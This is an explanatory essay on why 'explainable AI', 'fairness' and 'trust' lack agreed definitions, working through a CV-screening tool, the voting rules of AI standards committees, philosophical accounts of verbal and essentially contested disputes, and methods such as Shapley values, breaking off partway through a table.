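# Why "explainable AI", "fairness" and "trust" lack agreed definitions, and whether standards can settle them

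## The three words and what a technical standard is

Laws, company policies and technical standards require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be "explainable", "fair" and "trustworthy", but none of these three words has an agreed definition. Engineers, courts, governments and the people whom AI systems affect use the words to mean different things, and the organisations that write technical standards have taken on part of the work of defining them. The difficulty arises in common situations, such as when an employer uses an AI tool to screen CVs and the tool rejects an applicant before anyone has read the application.

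Several people might now ask whether the tool is explainable, fair and trustworthy, and each would mean something different. The same tool could meet all of the developer's criteria and none of the applicant's. The developer wants to see which parts of a CV raise or lower the score, in order to find faults. The developer would call the tool fair if its error rates differ little between groups in test data, and trustworthy if it performs on new CVs as it did in testing. The applicant wants to know why this application failed and what would have changed the result. To the applicant, fair treatment means being judged on ability to do the job, and trust depends on there being a person who will answer a complaint. The employer needs an explanation that a recruiter can repeat to a candidate or a judge, a tool that is lawful and finds good staff, and enough confidence in it to stop rereading rejected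 CVs. A regulator wants records that an inspector can check, evidence about the groups that discrimination law protects, and somebody to hold responsible.

### How the tool reaches a decision

Such a tool starts from past applications. The developer turns each one into a row of numbers (years of experience, certificates, gaps in employment) and attaches a label: 1 if recruiters invited the person to an interview, 0 if they did not. Training is a search for the weights that bring the tool's scores as close as possible to those labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, the score *s* lies between 0 and 1:

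*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a starting value plus each number multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the trained model starts at −2, adds 0.4 for each year of relevant experience and 1 for a required certificate, and subtracts 1.2 for an employment gap of more than a year. An applicant with five years of experience, the certificate and such a gap gets *z* = −2 + 2 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which gives a score of 0.45. Without the gap, the score would be 0.73. Commercial tools use far more inputs and often far more complicated models, but they can also produce a score.

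An employer turns scores into decisions by setting a cut-off. With 1,000 applications and time for 100 interviews, it chooses one that about 100 people clear. An applicant who scores 0.45 is rejected if the cut-off is 0.5 but gets an interview if it is 0.4. The choice depends on how many interviews the employer will pay for and whether it minds more about turning away a good candidate or interviewing a poor one. The training data do not settle these questions.

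The label is also a choice. A tool trained on recruiters' past invitations predicts whom those recruiters would have invited, not who would do the job well. Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* describes such a tool, which observes an employer's hiring practices and adjusts its recommendations to match. If recruiters used to mark people down for career gaps, the weight of −1.2 applies their habit to every new applicant with a gap, including those who were ill or raising children. IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit Claiming Its AI Shuts Out Black, Disabled* recounts that Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after discovering that it favoured men.

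The closest real case to the rejected applicant's is a lawsuit against Workday, a US software company. Its recruiting tools may score, rank or recommend candidates from résumé data and the employer's preferences, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Derek Mobley sued in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and been rejected every time. The court found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they may have delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the central claims, as reported in CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). That ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether the tools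 discriminated. Workday maintains that the case has no merit.

### What a technical standard is and who writes one

A technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The official definition also requires the document's writers to reach consensus and a recognised body to approve it. This definition appears in the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), a review of the sociology of standards, opens with a familiar example, the shipping container. Because containers come in standard sizes, they stack neatly on trains, in ports and in the holds of ships.

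NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) points out that AI systems often work without any shared plug or protocol. AI standards therefore mainly give people common terms, norms for managing risk and comparable ways of measuring.

Several organisations write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. It first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021 and has a Danish secretariat. It adopts international standards where they fit and writes its own where European law requires something else. Since 2016,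 IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has run a series of standards projects on ethical questions in technology. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency without regulatory powers. It researches measurement, takes part in other bodies' committees and publishes voluntary guidance, including a 2023 framework for managing AI risks.

These committees use "consensus" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) have the committee's leadership judge whether opposition is sustained and whose interests count as concerned. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but opponents have no veto, though they may appeal.

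A proposed international standard normally goes through a working draft by experts, a committee draft for comment, a twelve-week vote and, if the committee makes technical changes after that vote, a six-week vote on the final version. In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote. The final draft needs votes in favour from two-thirds of the participating members (countries that have committed to active work) that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. If only 24 participating members vote, a result of 17 to 7 meets the first requirement but not the second, while 18 to 6 meets both.

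Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A country that objects to a definition of a word like "fair" because it puts the burden on the wrong people must therefore put that objection in technical form, or its vote will not count.

The rejected applicant has no direct say in setting these standards. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, but only countries can vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Europe, where national delegations vote in technical committees and partner and liaison organisations are observers. An applicant's interests therefore count in a ballot only if a national delegation takes them up.

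### Four things a standard can fix

Timmermans and Epstein divide standards into those that set the design of a product, the meaning of terms, the steps of a procedure, and the acceptable level of performance. Design matters less for the three words than for containers, and measurement matters more. The official vocabulary covers measurement separately, in Electropedia's entry for *testing standard* (2013), which includes test methods and related matters such as sampling and the use of statistics. A standard for AI can therefore usefully fix a vocabulary, a way of measuring, a procedure or an acceptable level of performance.

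Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to the employer, and that 60 men and 40 women clear the cut-off.

A vocabulary standard might define "bias" as a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups. The definition gives people arguing about bias a shared meaning for the word, but it doesn't set a test that a tool could pass or fail.

A measurement standard might define the selection rate as the number of people invited divided by the number who applied, set a minimum sample size, and require the tester to divide the lower rate by the higher. The rates here are 12% for men and 8% for women, so the result is 0.67. Two laboratories with the same data should get the same figure, but this doesn't settle whether 0.67 is acceptable.

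A procedural standard might require the vendor to calculate that figure before launch and every year afterwards, write down the reasons for any gap, and name a person who signs the record. A standard like this, which sets steps and records but no required result, is a process standard. A vendor can comply with it whether the figure is 0.67 or 0.95.

The tool fails only once somebody sets a pass mark, such as 0.8, and so decides how large a difference between men and women is too large. Timmermans and Epstein give the example of a maximum complication rate for a particular operation. Surgeons can report complication rates for years without anyone setting a maximum.

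The four are not listed in order of neutrality. A measurement standard that compares selection rates reflects a choice to leave out other comparisons, such as between the error rates for qualified men and qualified women. That kind of choice is easier to see in a pass mark, though, than in a formula or a definition.

Much of SC 42's output concerns concepts and governance. In June 2024 NIST counted 28 published projects, three of which focused on measurement. It found none, published or in progress, on measuring how deployed AI systems affect society. The committee's documents must serve hospitals, banks and employers, so pass marks are hard to write. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It asks instead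 for requirements on how providers choose and justify their own.

### Reports, specifications and full standards

Standards committees publish several kinds of document with different weight, though people often call anything with an ISO number a standard. The table lists the ISO and IEC rules and the requirements for national members in Europe from CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables* and a related list of definitions.

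| Document | Content | Vote in ISO and IEC | Duty of national members of CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only | Simple majority | None |
| Technical specification | May contain requirements, often on an unsettled subject | Two-thirds in favour | Announce it; conflicting national standards may stay |
| Full standard | May contain requirements | Two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | Adopt it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards |

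A committee may choose a technical specification because the technology is still changing or because its members cannot agree. CEN-CENELEC's listed reasons for choosing one include doubt about whether consensus exists. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard.

SC 42's dedicated documents on the three words are of the lighter kinds. In NIST's June 2024 list, the committee's overviews of bias and trustworthiness are technical reports, and its drafts on explainability and on the treatment of unwanted bias (bias that someone has judged wrong) are technical specifications. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the science was immature or the members disagreed. NIST listed terminology and tests for bias as ready for standards, but techniques for explainability as still needing significant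 foundational work.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards published by ISO or CEN are voluntary in themselves, but governments can change that by using them in regulation or procurement. For example, a public employer might refuse to buy a screening tool whose vendor does not comply with a standard.

The European Union has a more elaborate method. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" in support of a particular law. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the cited standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product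 must now show that it falls short. CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the EU AI Act of 2024.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, because a provider may show compliance by other means. But the European Court of Justice held in 2016 that they form part of EU law, as NIST notes in its plan. According to the Joint Research Centre, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations, such as technical reports, cannot support the presumption of conformity.

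However, a standard does not have to set a pass mark to give a vendor the presumption of conformity. Suppose a cited standard required the vendor of the CV tool to measure and record selection rates and justify any gap, but set no limit on the gap. A vendor who did this and found a ratio of 0.67 would have the presumption for the requirements that the standard covers. The applicant could still sue under discrimination law, which the presumption does not affect. But an authority enforcing the AI Act that thought 0.67 too low would have to prove its case against a vendor who had fully followed the standard.

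## Four reasons why people disagree about a word

There are four reasons why the developer, the employer and the rejected applicant might disagree about whether the CV tool is explainable and fair. They might use one word in several senses, or mean the same thing by it but measure that thing in different ways. They might want several things that no tool can deliver together. Or they might have different values, and so disagree about what matters or who should lose out. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different remedy.

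| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One word, several senses (a verbal dispute) | The developer calls the tool explainable because engineers can list the weight of every input. The applicant denies it because nobody gave a reason for the rejection. | A separate name for each sense |
| One sense, several measures (a measurement dispute) | Everyone wants the tool to find people who will do the job well. One side measures this by recruiters' past invitations, the other by supervisors' ratings after a year. | Evidence about which measure is better |
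| Goals that cannot all be met (a goal conflict) | The employer wants to interview every qualified applicant and to hold only 100 interviews, but 150 applicants are qualified. | More money or a better method, or else a choice |
| Different values (a value conflict) | The employer thinks a career gap may count against people if it predicts performance. The applicant thinks nobody should lose an interview for having been ill. | A decision that somebody has to defend |

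A single argument can contain all four.

### One word with several senses

Academic disciplines often use the same word with different meanings. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and quantitative researchers use "fairness". US discrimination law has two tests. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that the company could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lawyers also speak of fair process, which lets people see the evidence and challenge it. Social scientists look at how a person's position in society shapes their opportunities. Computer scientists who allocate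 network capacity often use "fair" to mean "in equal portions".

These people could all study the CV tool and reach different verdicts on its fairness without contradicting one another. A lawyer might find that the penalty for career gaps affects disabled applicants more than others. A sociologist might find that few people from poor districts can afford the required certificate, and an engineer might find equal error rates for men and women.

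Mulligan and colleagues suggest asking what a speaker wants to rule out by calling something fair. They offer six headings for comparing uses of the word: the theory behind it, its relationship to society, what counts as unfairness, whom it protects, what it provides, and the context. They advise against rigid definitions because they want to keep the differences between uses visible. A vocabulary standard could follow this advice by giving each sense its own entry rather than choosing one.

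People can test whether they disagree about anything besides a word by separating its senses and seeing whether any disagreement remains. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from an old example by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

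Chalmers turns this into a test:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal. If there is one, the parties can argue about that instead.

When the word "explainable" is banned from the argument about the CV tool, the developer says that engineers can list what each input adds to the applicant's score, and the applicant says that nobody gave a reason for the rejection. Each accepts the other's statement, so if they disagree about nothing else, the dispute was purely verbal. But if the applicant adds that employers owe a reason to everyone they reject, and the employer denies this, the dispute was only partly verbal. The test's result therefore applies only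 to the people involved and their beliefs, since another pair could use the same sentences and disagree about more than the word.

A dispute about a word can still be worth settling. Chalmers points to laws and contracts, where the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" seriously affects people's lives, and to words like "torture", whose associations influence how people judge an act. If the employer's contract promises an "explainable" tool, money depends on the definition even when everyone agrees about how the tool works.

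Choosing a definition also means proposing how to use a word, not only reporting how people use it. Brun (2022) notes in *Re-engineering contested concepts* that a statement about what something is often serves as such a proposal. Someone who says that North Korea is not a democracy may be urging others not to use "democracy" in a way that includes it. A standards committee that defines "explainable" is also making a proposal, and vendors will then advertise their products as meeting its definition.

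### One sense with several measures

People who agree on what a word means may still disagree about how to measure it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow from social science the idea of a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can. Their examples include socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. How well an applicant would do a job is also a construct. To measure it, a developer must assume how it relates to data such as recruiters' ratings.

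Suppose recruiters rated every past applicant. Each rating *r* combines the applicant's real ability *q* with an error *e*:

*r* = *q* + *e*

If the errors average zero, collecting more ratings brings the average rating closer to the truth. But if recruiters rate people with career gaps half a point too low, *e* averages −0.5 for those people, however many ratings are collected. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, which men exaggerate more often and by more than women do.

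Before relying on a measure, they would check its reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Some US school districts scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, and these scores were unreliable. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Validity concerns whether the numbers mean what people take them to mean. It is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. For supervisors' ratings as a measure of job performance, these become the following questions:

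- **Face validity:** do the ratings look plausible at all?
- **Content validity:** do they cover everything that doing the job well involves, and nothing else?
- **Convergent validity:** do they agree with other well-tested measures, such as a trial task?
- **Discriminant validity:** do they partly track something else, such as whether the supervisor likes the person?
- **Predictive validity:** do they predict related facts that went into no rating, such as customer complaints?
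- **Hypothesis validity:** do they support reasonable theories about performance, for example that training improves it?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens to people when employers use them?

US hospitals wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and they used models that measured need by predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar needs had different healthcare costs because they had different access to care. The hospitals' stated aim was clear, but their measure of need was faulty, and evidence about patients' health could show this.

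Some questions about a measure don't have such a factual answer. Assessing consequential validity includes asking what world we want to live in, and Jacobs and Wallach accept that values play a part throughout measurement. For example, an employer that measures performance by sales figures has already decided that helping colleagues counts for less.

### Goals that cannot all be met

With 150 qualified applicants and only 100 interviews, even a perfect screening tool would leave out at least 50 qualified people. No definition or better measure changes that. A single employer can face this conflict alone, since it may want to interview every qualified applicant and also to hold only 100 interviews.

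Other conflicts depend on circumstances. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, catalogue ten interactions between common goals for AI, such as accuracy, privacy and explainability. In some of them, one goal helps the other. Several of the conflicts could arise with the CV tool:

- A simpler model is easier to follow but may predict less well.
- If the vendor publishes the penalty for a career gap, some applicants will hide their gaps, and the honest ones will lose out.
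- To find out whether the tool rejects disabled applicants more often, somebody has to record who is disabled, which reduces privacy.

People should check whether such a conflict exists before choosing a side. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) report in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that researchers question whether explainable models have to perform worse. The vendor can train a simple model and a complicated one on the same CVs and compare them. If the simple one predicts equally well, the vendor can use an explainable model without losing accuracy.

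Datta and colleagues also describe a conflict in US credit law, which restricts lenders from collecting demographic information about borrowers. They argue that the restriction supports discrimination in mortgage lending, although it resembles the idea of achieving fairness by leaving out sensitive facts. They also describe conflicts within a single goal, since several popular fairness formulas cannot in general all hold at once.

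### Different values

People who agree that two goals conflict may still rank them differently. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) surveys people about such choices. In one question, developers find that making a system treat everyone equally may require collecting more sensitive data, and respondents say whether fairness or privacy should come first. Because the question explains what each word means, people who answer differently are less likely to be using the words in different senses.

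The dispute about career gaps survives Chalmers's test. The employer says it is fair to mark people down for a gap of more than a year, and the applicant, who was ill, says it is unfair. They would still disagree if both accepted that such gaps predict slightly weaker performance and neither could use the words "fair", "just" or "unbiased". The employer would say that recruiters may count anything that predicts performance, as long as they count it for everyone. The applicant would say that nobody should lose an interview because of an illness, even if hiring becomes a little less accurate.

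In Chalmers's variant, each sense gets a number. "Fair₁" might mean applying the same rule to everyone, and "fair₂" not penalising people for misfortune. Both sides can then agree that the tool is fair₁ and not fair₂. The remaining question is which kind of fairness employers owe applicants.

The test would stop working if somebody also banned "owe", "should" and every other moral word, because neither side could then state the disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he does not think it makes a moral dispute merely verbal.

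Value conflicts can also look like technical ones. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debates about fairness formulas are often debates about values. Their main case is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics compared its error rates for Black and white defendants, while its vendor compared how often a high score was correct in each group. Choosing between these comparisons means choosing which kind of equality to prefer, and the people most affected by the tool may find it hard to join a debate about formulas.

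The employer and the applicant may share a concept of fairness even if they mean different things by "fair". In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1971) distinguishes the concept of justice from rival conceptions of it. People who share the concept agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but their conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

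Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of society, and he did not treat justice and fairness as the same concept, but his distinction between a concept and its conceptions applies here too. The employer and the applicant could both agree that a fair tool draws no arbitrary distinctions between applicants, but they would disagree about whether a career gap is an arbitrary one. Rawls says that separating the concept from its conceptions "settles no important questions".

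Some philosophers doubt that there is always a shared concept. Brun observes that theorists of freedom disagree even about its basic structure, and that some critics rejected Rawls's account of what everyone means by justice. Bosworth, in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, argues that every attempt to find something that unites the conceptions backfires. Brun thinks something less than a shared concept may be enough, such as agreement on some clear cases. The employer and the applicant could both call it unfair to reject somebody for their surname, and that might give them enough common ground to argue about the rest.

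### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, claimed that people can argue endlessly, yet reasonably, about the right use of "art", "democracy" or "social justice". He imagined a game like skittles in which nobody keeps score and the champion is whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin. Each team's supporters call it the champion and try to win over the others, and there is no rule for deciding between them.

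Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example, or exemplar, whose authority they accept.
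7. It is plausible that continued competition between the uses keeps up or improves the original achievement.

The last two conditions answer the objection that the teams may be playing different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, and only think they are rivals. Gallie replied that they are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same admired team and gave different weight to different parts of its play.

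Fairness meets the first five conditions with little difficulty. It is a term of praise, and it covers equal rules, good reasons, outcomes and a chance to be heard. People rank these differently, their views of what fairness requires change over time, and those who have argued about hiring know the opposing view. The exemplar is harder to find. US law has one in the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. When the Supreme Court upheld a law school's use of race in admissions in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), Justice Thomas argued that the same guarantee forbade it. People in different countries who argue about a CV tool share no such text.

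Gallie applied this condition loosely, though. For democracy, he accepted a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and a history of opposing discrimination might count for fairness in the same way. The seventh condition is a guess about the future, since competing ideas of fairness may improve hiring or only prolong lawsuits.

Mulligan and colleagues call fairness essentially contested, and so do Jacobs and Wallach, who use the term loosely for any construct that people understand in several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting ways. That would include many words that are only ambiguous.

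"Explainability" is a weaker candidate because people value it mostly for what it makes possible. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes a scheme from the European Commission's expert group on AI in which explainability is one part of transparency, and transparency helps to make a system trustworthy. The word also has no obvious exemplar, since a judge who gives reasons and an engineer who wants to trace a calculation are trying to do different things. Datta and colleagues call "explainability" an overloaded term and use "model transparency" instead, for techniques that help people understand a model's decisions. The change has little effect on their argument, but if they had replaced "fairness" with another phrase, people would have started arguing about the new phrase.

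Some disagreements about explainability would remain even if people used different words. Researchers dispute whether it is enough to explain a model's output afterwards with a separate method, or whether developers should use only models that people can follow directly. Part of the dispute is factual, because the separate method's explanation may not match what produced the output. Another part is about which reasons a rejected applicant should be given for the process to be fair. The word "explainability" is therefore mainly ambiguous, and people can state the value conflicts attached to it without using the word.

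Trust, as an attitude, fails Gallie's first condition, because people can trust a swindler. "Trustworthy" is a term of praise, and the expert group's version has three parts: a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. But some definitions leave little to contest. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold predefined commitments, which the system's designers typically specify. The CV tool could meet that definition even though the applicant had no say in the commitments. Much of the argument is then about who sets the commitments and whether they include fairness.

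Critics also object that if no principle can decide between two uses, arguing about them may seem irrational. Gallie answered with the example of a wavering supporter who sees one team play superbly and changes sides. Supporters of other teams stay loyal but admit that the performance was impressive. Similarly, an argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert. This makes the disputes reasonable, but it doesn't show that they must be endless. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004) points out that a contested concept need not be essentially contested. People who disagree about justice now might agree one day.

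A more serious weakness is the exemplar requirement, which is supposed to distinguish a real contest from a confusion. Gallie relaxed it for his own examples. He admitted that art has had several independent traditions, and said only that in an intelligent discussion it is fairly easy to see which of them people have in mind. If a loose family of traditions is enough, people who are confused could claim to share one too.

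Gallie also worried that people who accepted his theory might give up hope of persuading their opponents and decide to silence them. He thought it more reasonable to treat opposing views as lasting sources of useful criticism, which would improve the argument. A standards committee faces a milder version of the same choice. Members who conclude that they will never agree on "fair" can record the rival meanings and the reasons for each, or stop arguing and put one meaning to a vote.

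## What "explainable" can mean

People who call an AI system explainable may mean any of four things, which come apart in the case of the CV tool:

- **An interpretable model:** a person can follow the model's own working. A recruiter can add up the three weighted inputs and arrive at the applicant's score of 0.45.
- **A post hoc explanation:** a separate method gives an account of the output afterwards. If the vendor switches to a model with thousands of inputs, a second program might report that the career gap lowered this score the most.
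- **A justification:** somebody gives a reason why the decision was right. The employer says why a career gap should count against an applicant at all.
- **Disclosure:** the vendor publishes which past applications it used for training, how it tested the tool and who is responsible for it.

A tool can have any of these without the others. Anyone can follow the three-input model, but that doesn't justify its penalty for past illness.

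Researchers do not use separate names for the four. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 terms that the literature often uses interchangeably, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking". Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, found 15 definitions of explainable AI in 19 papers on education. Three are almost identical in wording, but others differ on whether explainable AI is a set of techniques, an ability of machines, a field of research or a movement.

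Careful writers also use the same word to mean different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "transparency" for understanding how a model works. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls that "interpretability" and uses "transparency" for information about how people design, test and govern a system. A vendor could therefore promise transparency in Mittelstadt's sense without helping anyone understand how its model works.

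Mittelstadt also reports a scheme from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, with six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the developer did about fairness, about safety and about social impact. An applicant could receive full explanations of responsibility, fairness, safety and impact and still not know why the score was 0.45.

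### Models that people can follow

Lipton distinguishes three ways people can understand a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it always reaches the same solution.

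The CV tool has all three. It would no longer be simulatable if it had 3,000 inputs, and it would no longer be decomposable if those inputs were unnamed mixtures of other numbers. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. A small network may also be easier to follow than a very long list of rules.

Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the penalty for a career gap might shrink if the vendor added another input.

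The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If it matches 90% of outputs, it is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

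The evidence on accuracy depends on the data and on which simple model one tries. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five standard models on 24 datasets. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the best model, which combines many decision trees, averaged 82.7%. All five used default settings, and Rudin's approach can offer better models than logistic regression, so the real gap may be smaller. Where a gap remains, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Lipton gives a reason to sometimes choose the black box, which is that a model doctors find easy to accept could be worse for patients in the long run.

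In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those ends. An employer who wants to know whether the CV tool rejects disabled applicants more often can count the rejections without examining the model's weights.

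But people can test only for faults they have thought of. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The model would have passed an accuracy test on the hospitals' records, but using it to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered people with asthma. A doctor reading an interpretable model could notice such a rule without having suspected it. Krishnan is right that the word is vague, but whether people can do without interpretable models depends on how well they can list the possible faults in advance.

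### Reasons for the person affected

Tim Miller's 2019 review of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people usually want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes, not a complete list. The rejected applicant wants to know why the score was below the cut-off of 0.5 rather than above it.

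At least two answers are true for the three-input model. Without the career gap, the score would have been 0.73. With the gap but six years of experience instead of five, it would have been 0.55. If a vendor mentioned only the experience, the applicant would have an accurate and useful explanation but would never learn that the tool penalises career gaps.

Neither answer justifies the decision. Lipton observes that people can contest a decision only if the explanation contains claims that could turn out to be false, and if there is a way to challenge those claims and change the decision. If the employer says that the gap lowered the score, the applicant can prove that there was no gap. But to argue that illness should not count, the applicant needs the employer's reason for counting it, and that reason is not in the model. Sokol and Flach therefore treat explanation as an exchange in which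 people can ask for a different explanation or dispute the one they are given.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the output, and what researchers call plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Suppose the vendor trains a text generator on recruiters' old rejection letters, and the applicant receives a generated explanation that other candidates had shown more leadership. Many applicants would believe this, although the tool has no input for leadership.

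Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. People also give such explanations. In university admissions, for example, talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination by race or gender.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to state which of the two qualities they are evaluating. They also want to measure faithfulness by degree, because no method may be able to meet a yes-or-no definition. This partly answers Rudin, since an imperfect explanation may be faithful enough for some purposes. But somebody still has to decide how faithful an explanation must be when it is given to a rejected applicant.

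Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in 2017. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises them as tests on the model alone, simplified tasks with lay people, and real tasks with experts. Tests with experts on real tasks are rare, though often the most relevant to a decision. Tests with people show whether an explanation helps them, but a persuasive explanation can pass even if it is unfaithful to the model.

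To test faithfulness itself, researchers have several methods, which Sarpong and Commey review:

- **Remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest** and see how far the output moves. The altered CV may look like no real CV, though, and the model may be reacting to that.
- **Remove those inputs from all the data and train again.** This avoids the strange CVs, but the tester is now examining a new model.
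- **Replace the model's weights with random numbers.** An explanation that hardly changes cannot have been about the model. Guided backpropagation, which highlights parts of an image, failed this test.
- **Plant a shortcut in the training data,** check that the model uses it, and see whether the explanation finds it. Here the tester knows the right answer, but only for the planted shortcut.

These tests often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method that came first on one measure of faithfulness often came last on another. People can therefore agree on what "faithful" means and still argue about whether a given explanation is faithful.

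### Two answers from one formula

Shapley values are one of the most popular ways to explain a model's output. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In AI, the inputs are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. An input's share is how much the expected output changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time.

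*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example in which a model's two inputs are always equal. Suppose *x*₁ is 1 if an applicant has the required certificate and *x*₂ is 1 if the applicant took a preparation course. Half the applicants have both and half have neither. The model ignores the course and outputs *x*₁, so its average output is 0.5. An applicant with both gets 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

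The formula needs an expected output when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to calculate it. The interventional version fixes the known input and draws the other from all applicants, as if the two were unrelated. The observational version draws the other input only from applicants who share the known value.

| What is known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
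|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the course alone is known. The observational version infers that someone who took the course has the certificate, so it expects an output of 1. With two inputs there are two orders to average:

| Order | Interventional credit | Observational credit |
|---|---|---|
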